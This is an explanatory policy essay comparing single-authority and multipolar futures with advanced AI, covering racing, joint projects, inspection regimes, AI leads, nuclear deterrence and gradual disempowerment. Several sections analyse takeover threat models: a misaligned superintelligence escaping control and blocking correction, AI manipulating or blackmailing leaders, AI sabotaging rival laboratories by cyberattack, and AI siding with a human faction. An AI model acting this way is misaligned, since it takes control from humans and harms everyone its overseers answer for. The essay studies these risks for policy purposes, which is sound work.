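# One AI authority or several national programmes: what unipolar and multipolar futures imply for policy

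## What do "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean, and what choice do governments face?

"Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how power is distributed in a world with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In a unipolar outcome, one actor holds decisive power over the rest. That actor could be a government, an alliance, a company or an AI system that no person controls. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the others. Scholars of international relations already used the words for states, and called the 1990s unipolar because the United States then had no equal. Raemon and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

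"Unipolar" and "multipolar" are the ends of a scale. If Washington and Beijing each ran one large programme and every other country rented its AI from one of them, the world would be multipolar by the definition above, although most countries would have very little power.

No government can choose an outcome directly, but it can choose a policy. It can try to build the most powerful AI before its rivals do. It can join other governments in placing the development of such AI, or the limits on it, under one international body. Or it can accept that several countries will develop advanced AI in parallel, perhaps with some rules between them. Each policy rests on separate judgements about which outcome is likely, which is desirable and which is feasible. For example, someone may think that one country will probably dominate, dislike the prospect, and still doubt that any treaty could prevent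 it.

### The technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions differ in the level of ability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set a higher standard, requiring an AI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many now expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it has already arrived. A treaty whose duties began "at AGI" would need its own test for AGI, because its signatories could disagree by years about when it had arrived.

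Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it as systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. Governments care about superintelligence largely because it might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

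An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academic and company researchers, describes it as years of advances compressed into months or less. AI systems add to the research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which add still more to the workforce. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that AI did about 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in early 2026, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence for an explosion preliminary and in places mixed. Scarce computing power, long training runs or tasks that are hard to automate could slow or stop this feedback loop.

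Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes it from control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Alignment is hard partly because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but quite different behaviour afterwards. If both alignment and control fail badly enough, the result is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems.

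Compute is the chips and computing work that developers use to train and run AI. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes many thousands of advanced chips to train. Barnett and Scher think this probably makes large projects visible to foreign governments for now, though they warn that could change.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and anyone who copies the finished set has the model without having paid to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. If a powerful system had only one holder, a thief who stole its weights could quickly become a second, provided the thief had enough compute to run it.

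### Bostrom's singleton

Much of the writing on unipolar outcomes goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, which Bostrom says include taxation and the allocation of territory.

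Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. He imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people accept the code and can detect and punish those who break it, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. It counts as a singleton if it prescribes enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society.

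World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one type of singleton. A singleton could contain many different independent groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce just a few conditions, such as basic security, so that people hardly noticed it in daily life. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's leading example of such a problem is a dangerous arms race.

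The terms "singleton" and "unipolar outcome" overlap but don't mean the same thing. If two hundred states all obeyed a self-enforcing code, the world would look multipolar to anyone who counted governments, but Bostrom would still call it a singleton. This distinction is useful for policy because it means the world could come under a single order without anyone conquering it.

Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He thought life originating on Earth would more likely than not form one eventually, but he gave no date and was not endorsing the outcome. His prediction relies on a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states and nation states to multinational organisations. A trend over thousands of years is weak evidence about the next twenty years, and Bostrom noted that wider use of cryptography might work against the trend.

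### Projects, power and rules

Discussions of one AI authority versus several often conflate three things that can vary independently: how many projects build advanced AI, who holds power afterwards, and who makes the rules.

Several companies now build frontier models and compete within and across borders, with the United States and China in the lead. National governments make most of the binding rules, and no actor dominates the world through AI. Development, rule-making and power are all divided among several actors, which may be why people treat them as a single question.

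An inspection authority would change only one of the answers. It would set limits on AI development and check compliance but build no AI itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. With an equivalent for AI, many developers in many countries could keep working under one rule-maker. The authority would hardly be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it would have no say over taxes or territory and might be unable to defend itself against a great power that wanted to abolish it.

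Putting all the work into one project still leaves open how many governments control it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares possible Western projects, including a national project and an allied project under US leadership. (The NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.) Either could gather the most advanced work in one place. The paper considers the national project probably the most secure, but also a significant concentration of power that could be misused against democracy. An allied project would be somewhat less secure, but harder to misuse because several governments would have to agree.

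The same paper treats an inspectorate like the IAEA and a treaty like the NPT as separate from the allied project that would build AI. A government could want any one of the three without the others.

### The courses open to governments

Racing is a policy whose main aim is to reach AGI or superintelligence before rivals. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is critical of the idea, explains that advocates think a race is inevitable because superintelligence could confer a decisive military advantage, and that attempts at cooperation may therefore be dangerously naive. In the victory scenario described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the winner would neutralise its opponents by threat or force, then offer them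 non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting non-proliferation and safety norms.

People who think developing superintelligence is extremely dangerous tend to want international cooperation, but they disagree about what a common body should do. Some want a joint project, an organisation that develops advanced AI and that several governments own and oversee. Others want an inspection authority, with limits that could be as mild as a safety standard or as strict as a worldwide moratorium. Both depend on verification, the technical and legal means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A joint project needs it because its members have to know that nobody is running a rival project in secret.

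In parallel national development, several countries each develop advanced AI, with or without agreed rules between them. A government may run the work itself or leave it to companies. This approach appeals to many middle powers, which are countries with real economic or technical weight but no leading frontier developer. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes their hope of depending less on the United States and China and of gaining as much from using AI as from inventing it.

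The table below matches each course with the kinds of world it could produce.

| Course | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Unipolar: the winner dominates and can set rules for everyone | A rival dominates (unipolar); the race ends in a draw (multipolar); war; loss of control |
| Joint project | Unipolar under shared control: one body holds the most powerful systems and its members govern it together | The strongest member takes it over (unipolar); members leave and build their own AI (multipolar); loss of control |
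| Inspection authority | Multipolar under one rule-maker: developers in several countries keep within common limits | A secret project gains a decisive lead (unipolar); the limits collapse and an open race begins; loss of control |
| Parallel national development | Multipolar: several countries hold advanced AI and none can dominate | One country pulls far ahead (unipolar); war; loss of control, perhaps through the least careful developer |

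Barnett and Scher give rough risk ratings for four scenarios that resemble some of the courses in the table. They rate an American project that races for global dominance as high-risk for loss of control, war and "lock-in", meaning that harmful values or conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime, become permanent. They rate its risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low, since few people would have access to the technology. If governments leave development to companies with little regulation, Barnett and Scher expect a high risk of misuse and loss of control, and a medium risk of war and lock-in. They rate an internationally agreed halt as low-risk on everything except lock-in, where the risk is medium. They rate the risk of war as high in the fourth scenario, in which countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

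These ratings are the judgements of two authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks alignment is easier would rate the halt less favourably relative to the other scenarios. None of the four scenarios is a joint project, so the ratings do not cover that option.

### Why a policy and its outcome can come apart

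Governments could choose parallel development because they want a multipolar world and still end up with a single winner, even if no state set out to dominate. Chan and colleagues describe how a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Middle powers are especially exposed to this risk. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, countries that are behind will never catch up.

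A joint project can also fall under the control of one member. Suppose that twelve governments founded one and put its data centre in the largest member's territory, where the electricity is. The host government could send soldiers to seize the data centre, or an official could keep a copy of the weights. Either way, the host would have the AI, even if the charter gave every member a vote. The organisation's own managers are also a concern. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

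The result of racing depends heavily on what the other side does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this as a game in which each state chooses its best response to its rival's policy, weighing how bad an unaligned superintelligence would be against how bad losing would be. Depending on how bad each outcome is, both sides may find it rational to pause, or a race may be the only stable result. In another version of the game, the obstacle to a pause is coordination, and in a third, the two sides' positions are asymmetric. A government cannot tell which of these games it is in from its own policy alone.

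A bid for dominance may also lead to war before anyone achieves it. The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that rivals with civilisation-destroying weapons might attack first if a takeover merely seemed likely. Rendall and colleagues observe that a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself become dominant. The outcome would then be unipolar, but every government would have lost the race.

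One course can also lead to another. The winner of a race might impose an inspection regime on everyone else. An agreement to limit AI might end in a joint project, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats creating one as a possible condition for relaxing the limits, assuming all other developers would still be bound by them. A race can also stop if its leaders have prepared for that. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that an American government project would probably aim to reach AGI before adversaries do, and that keeping autocracies from global dominance should be a priority. But it advises the project's leaders to prepare emergency pause procedures and plans for high-stakes diplomacy from the start, so that they can abandon the race if compelling evidence shows that they cannot build AGI safely at that speed.

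## Would the first country to build superintelligence gain lasting dominance?

Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage is demanding. The holder's advantage must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) adopt this definition in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* and describe how the first project to build AGI might meet it. A large enough intelligence explosion would take the project quickly from AGI to superintelligence. The project might then build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. They call this scenario speculative, but think nobody can yet rule out an explosion fast, sustained and concentrated enough to make it possible.

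To dominate in this way, a country needs a lead in AI, and AI-driven research has to widen that lead. The country must then turn better AI into economic or military power before its rivals copy the technology, steal it, catch up on their own or attack. If any step fails, the country could still end up richer and safer than before, but it would not dominate.

### How large leads are now

The United States leads China in AI by several months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI models into its Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

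Estimates of how far a model lags depend on who tests it. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model, a leading Chinese system, about two months behind the American frontier in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put it about eight months behind. V4 nearly matched the best American model in mathematics, but it scored 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI had not published, and 46% against 79% on abstract reasoning puzzles. Unpublished tests deserve more weight, because developers can tune a model to a public test and the questions can leak into its training data. CAISI works for one of the two competitors, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

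Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%. This is consistent with the lags above, since a small difference in scores can take months to close.

Open-weight models are a useful guide to how far a country without a frontier developer would lag if it relied on free downloads. In May, Epoch AI (2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the true gap may be larger, because public tests understate it by almost a factor of two.

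A lag in months can also understate how far ahead the leader is. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The lag counts back to the date when a closed model first reached the follower's score, so it leaves out the distance to the current leader (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The same problem appears in Epoch AI's figures, where the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 8 points represents almost seven months of progress.

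The gap between American and Chinese models looks wide in cyber operations, one of the quickest ways to turn an AI lead into power over a rival. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model that its developer planned to release as open-weight. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven. In a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did in 20 cases on average. Still, K3 got further into the network than the best open-weight model of the previous month, which had averaged 11 steps. The network also had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about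 attacks on a well-guarded laboratory.

Companies can lose the lead faster than countries do. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, Google DeepMind overtook OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI regained first place 16 days later. Epoch counts both companies as American, so the United States kept the lead.

These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models. A company might keep a stronger model for its own researchers for months, and that model would matter most at the start of an intelligence explosion. The general indices also don't measure how well a model does AI research, or how much compute a country has to run it on.

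### The arithmetic of a lead

If AI capability doubles every T months, a country with a lead of L months is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead makes its AI twice as capable as its rival's. If AI research cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead spans almost nine doublings and makes its AI about 400 times as capable.

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead |
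|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | about 400 | about 165,000 |

Capability is easiest to think of as the amount of research that each side's AI systems can do. It has no agreed unit, so a factor of 400 does not mean 400 times the intelligence or military power.

The full factor would also take four months to appear. When the leader enters the fast phase, its rival's capability is still doubling every four months. Four months later, the leader's capability has doubled almost nine times, and the rival has just reached the level at which the leader's fast phase began. If both then double every two weeks, the ratio stays at about 400. If the explosion instead reaches a limit after six weeks, the leader gains only three doublings, and a rival on the same path will draw level four months after the leader stops.

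The AI researcher Beren (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that one AI can pull decisively ahead only if the time it takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor. A close race therefore makes dominance harder, even if the intelligence explosion is fast.

### Why the factor may stay small

AI research includes a lot of waiting. Suppose that researchers spend half of today's four-month doubling time thinking and programming, and the other half waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. AI systems that did the thinking and programming instantly would cut the doubling time only to two months. A four-month lead would then amount to a factor of 4.

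Beren argues that training time would also limit how far a leader could pull ahead. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so in a moderately close race the leader would complete very few cycles of self-improvement before its rival began its own. Early writers on the intelligence explosion imagined cycles of seconds to hours because they assumed an AI would think at roughly the clock speed of its chips, but current models think millions of times more slowly than that. Getting more chips and electricity also takes months or years, however clever the AI is.

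He also suspects that each improvement will be harder to find than the last. Developers must double training resources for each further fixed reduction in a model's errors. Training methods have improved by a roughly constant percentage a year, but the number of people working on them has probably grown exponentially, so keeping that pace may take ever more effort. If returns do diminish, followers gradually close the gap.

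But Beren holds this view weakly and gives reasons to doubt it. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, and as far as he knows, the industry's workforce didn't grow to match. An AI might learn new skills continuously, as people do, without waiting for a full training run. Developers can also improve the software around a model much faster than the model itself.

Industrial production may limit the leader's advantage more than research does. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings, would double in about a year after AGI. At that rate, a four-month industrial lead would give the leader an advantage of only a factor of 1.26. Davidson also calculates that a single company starting with $1 trillion of physical capital could overtake the rest of the world by doubling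 it every month for nine months. It would then have $512 trillion, compared with the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He would bet against such fast growth immediately after AGI, although he later added that it becomes more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

Procurement is slower still, because it involves people who disagree. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody still has to build the factories, and the armed forces must then make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, with different departments wanting different things. Fearon concludes that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient,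 and that a country's ability to do so depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could also dominate without attacking anyone if its economy outgrew all the others combined. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so those growing at the same rate keep their relative sizes. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth faster than exponential. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, which pays for still more labour.

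Davidson models this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. If two economies start at 60 and 40 units, the smaller reaches only about 118 by the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, to 6,000. The larger economy's share of the total rises from 60% to 98%. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

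Trade makes it harder for the leading country to outgrow the others, because they can trade with one another and grow as a single bloc. To outgrow that bloc, the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half if it led in AGI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

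The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is usually faster than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the last century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included one graph of how performance rose with computing time, made it much easier for competitors to build similar models. Products such as robots are even harder to protect because any buyer can take them apart.

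The leader would also have commercial reasons to share. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in Germany on how to build advanced robots with existing machines. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that enrich American companies, and those companies might lose customers to Chinese AI.

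He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is that an American-led alliance extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc would then be dominant, and its members would still have to settle who held power within it.

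### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to gaining dominance by military force. Fearon notes that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's much larger arsenal does not change this, and Fearon thinks an economy multiplied by AGI would not either.

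To escape this situation, a country would need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. For the strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same time, which would involve thousands of uncertain steps. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, they would all work in only 37% of attempts. Backup systems could improve those odds, but nobody could test the complete operation beforehand, and the enemy could add decoys or move its launchers at random.

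A missile shield would face similar countermeasures. An enemy could use missiles that change course unpredictably, smuggle small bombs into the country, or place them on the seabed near its ports. Fearon notes that Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. To protect the systems that control nuclear weapons from cyberattacks, he recommends using printed code tables and separating the systems more strictly from outside networks. He expects most successful cyberattacks on these systems to disable the weapons only temporarily.

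Fearon applies these arguments to superintelligence as well as AGI, but he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. MacAskill and Hadshar include something similar in their list of what a superintelligence might do, which is to manoeuvre other governments into serving its goals without using force. Whether an AI could do this is therefore one of the main uncertainties in the military case, and there is little evidence either way because such systems don't yet exist.

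Fearon's case is strongest for countries that already have well-hidden nuclear weapons. It is much weaker for the many countries with none, unless a nuclear-armed ally would fight for them. It also concerns invasion and coercion, and a nuclear arsenal would not stop a rival's economy from growing faster. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize disputed territory. He also accepts that conventional operations would become far more powerful in the short run if one side could find every intrusion in its own systems and disable the other side's communications.

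Governments need years to build new submarines or redesign their command systems. If a rival's AI went from modest to superhuman in a few months, they would have to rely on the protections already in place.

### Theft, attack and coalitions

A rival might catch up by stealing the leader's model. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts argue espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Suppose a rival steals the model weights and has the model running a month later on as many chips as the leader uses. With a doubling time of two weeks, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 4.5 instead of 400. If the rival had fewer chips, the stolen model would do research more slowly.

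Spying may become harder just when it matters most. A reader who commented on an online copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know anything worth leaking and no human spy can join the team. The reader thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is plausible for research secrets but less so for the model weights, because people would presumably still maintain the data centres that store them, at least at first.

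The leader would have only a few months to cripple its competitors. Beren thinks the quickest method would be a cyberattack on their laboratories. An AI inside a rival's systems could delete the rival's models or introduce small errors that engineers might take a long time to find. Defenders have generally had the advantage against cyberattacks, and they would have capable AI of their own, but he suspects that a full superintelligence would be very good at such attacks. Winning political influence or buying up all the world's chips would probably take too long.

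Rivals can also act together. Beren compares the situation to strategy games in which each conquest makes the next one easier. The largest empire usually wins against computer opponents, but human opponents often stop it by forming an alliance when they see what is happening. A leading AI might be stronger than any one of its rivals but weaker than several combined. He admits that real states have found alliances harder to form than players do, since they communicate less easily and want things other than relative power.

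MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that governments outside the leading project could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for chip-making, until the leader gave them access to the model weights. This would work less well against a group of allied governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain. A private company would be in a weaker position than a single country or an alliance, because its own government could monitor it and take it over.

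If rivals held out long enough, the leader might approach the limits of what technology can do, and the others would then catch up. Davidson describes one way the leader could prevent this. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used its lead to take control of energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system could permanently keep most of the available resources. Other governments would have a strong reason to intervene before that happened, but they would have to recognise the danger in time. A government that judged its rivals by their public releases could miss an intelligence explosion that began inside a company with an unreleased model.

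## Is the world safer with one authority or with several powers?

A single authority would have no rival to race or fight, but no outsider could correct it if it went wrong. Several powers could restrain one another, but they might also rush, go to war or let dangerous tools spread. People often disagree about which is safer because they fear different things. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship will tend to prefer several powers, while someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics may prefer one.

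### The dangers of one authority

If one superintelligent AI dominates the world, the chance that humanity is safe is roughly the chance that this AI is aligned. Engineers usually learn from failures. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the design. This only works if people are still in charge afterwards. A dominant AI with the wrong aims could stop people from correcting it, and no other system would be strong enough to oppose it.

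An AI that did exactly what it was told could still serve the wrong people. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that AI could do much of their work, which would remove this limit on rulers' power. A small group inside the only advanced AI project might then seize power without having to persuade an army to follow it.

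A well-meaning authority could also make its mistakes permanent. If a world government had fixed its laws forever in 1800, slavery might still be legal in much of the world, and hardly any women would be able to vote. The introduction to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a 2026 interview with the philosopher, warns of "baking in errors we can't yet see". Kulveit and colleagues point out that abhorrent regimes of the past still relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime that relied on AI instead might survive without meeting those needs.

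The main argument for one authority is that it could develop AI more slowly. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill wants the developer to have at least a short-term monopoly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks pauses of just a few months each could make a great difference. A monopoly could also ban particularly dangerous uses of AI, bring forward uses with less military or economic value, and protect its model weights more easily.

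MacAskill does not want any single country to control superintelligence, because that could lead to a world dictatorship. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, he and Rose Hadshar argue that the first AGI project might itself become a world government, so it should preferably belong to several governments, ideally a coalition of democracies. Joint ownership would make a seizure of power harder, but it would help with a misaligned AI only by giving its developers more time to discover the problem.

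### The dangers of several powers

Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. For example, if a safety test takes six weeks and the nearest rival is four weeks behind, a developer that runs the test may lose its lead.

War is another danger, and it may take only one aggressor to start it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one AI among many stands to gain from a takeover, every stable outcome involves some conflict. The others might prefer peace, but they would have to arm themselves. The paper does not prove this, because its formal results cover one AI facing a united humanity. It also describes how people could make matters worse, since an AI with no reason to turn against humanity as a whole might gain by siding with one faction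 that offered to reward its loyalty.

With several powers, a dangerous tool could also escape from more organisations. Suppose each holder of an AI able to design pandemic viruses has a 1% chance each year of losing it to terrorists. The chance of at least one loss over a decade is about 10% with one holder and 63% with ten, if the holders' failures are independent. How much this matters depends on the defences, because countries might survive many leaks if they could produce a vaccine within days, but might not survive the first if they had no defence.

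### Harm that nobody chose

A world with several powers could also go wrong without a war, a theft or an AI that tries to take over. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, imagines competing companies that adopt AI able to do managers' jobs. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The others trade with one another faster and faster, until they can operate without people. Their goods are so cheap that it is hard to convince a court that they harm anyone. In one version, some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose importance. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen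 that people need.

Critch gives versions of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks fail to keep up or automate themselves, but the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if different people lead at different times or someone wanders off and catches up later. Fixing or closing one company's AI would therefore achieve little if a competitor took its place. Critch thinks people would also need to reduce the competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate more.

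The story has a weak point, because an AI manager that fully shared its owners' aims would presumably tell them that they were running out of water, and the companies' AI systems could then negotiate a limit on what they all used. The disaster would still happen only if company boards stopped asking questions because consultation slowed the business down, and the negotiations failed. Both are possible, since companies already fail to agree on limits that would benefit all of them.

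Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people influence the economy and the state by voting, by choosing what to buy, and by doing work that both need. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI replaced most workers, companies would have less reason to produce what people want, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

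Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people might remain rich for a while but have less and less say in how their society works. Eventually they might be unable to secure food or land. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. Competition between countries makes it harder to avoid, because a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. The strongest economies could then be the ones whose populations have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

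Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios hardly resist. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the danger but leaving out feedback that limits it, such as political movements against AI. He also argues that people will respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. His historical analogies don't show that resistance would succeed, and he expects it could bring major social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest. Resistance would therefore have the best chance while employers and governments still needed people.

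One authority could stop countries from competing to replace people with AI, but a world government with AI officials and AI soldiers would need its citizens even less than a national government would. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that redistribution gives the state economic power over people who live on its payments. The risk of gradual disempowerment therefore supports common limits on AI more than it supports giving all AI to one owner.

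### Ten systems or one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft called *The Polarity Problem* that several superintelligences would probably be safer than one. They consider AI systems that plan strategically and seek power, and suppose that each has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. A single winner would then have a 90% chance of being misaligned, but in a large population about a tenth would be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

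A guaranteed tenth of the power and a 10% chance of all of it give the same amount of power on average. The argument therefore works only if the guaranteed tenth is worth more than a tenth as much as complete control. This is plausible if survival is the goal, because keeping humanity alive might take only a tiny part of a superintelligent civilisation's resources. It is less plausible if the misaligned majority can take the guaranteed share away.

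The chance of having enough aligned systems depends heavily on how many humanity needs. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But one aligned system may not be enough to protect people from nine misaligned ones. The table below gives the chance of having enough aligned systems if each has a 10% chance of being aligned, and if developers have raised that chance to 90%.

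| Aligned systems needed | Each aligned with 10% chance | Each aligned with 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | almost 100% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | almost 100% |
| At least 6 of 10 | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| At least 9 of 10 | almost 0% | 74% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |
| One system only | 10% | 90% |

If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten systems are safer than one only if one or two aligned systems would be enough to keep the world safe. If the chance is 90%, ten are safer unless at least nine must be aligned. Having several systems is therefore a better safeguard when alignment usually works than when it usually fails.

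The bottom of the table matters if one misaligned system could ruin everyone, for example by releasing a virus that nobody could stop. All ten systems would have to be aligned, so a single system would be far safer. If aligned systems could block such attacks, the top of the table is the better guide.

These figures also assume that the systems succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely because developers use similar data and methods and hire one another's staff. If all ten systems shared every relevant flaw, they would be aligned or misaligned together, and the chance of having at least one ally would fall back to 10%. If there were a 50% chance that they shared every relevant flaw, and they were otherwise independent, the chance of at least one ally would be 38%.

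Similarity instead reduces the risk if one misaligned system is enough to ruin everyone. With the same 50% chance that all ten systems share a fate, the probability that all ten are aligned rises from almost nothing to 5%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that diversity has a drawback, because developers may find it harder to use the same method to align very different systems.

Shared flaws can also be hard to see. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes AI agents that all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence. Anyone monitoring them would think several independent checks had succeeded. A government that relied on ten AI systems to watch one another would need to know how differently their developers had built them.

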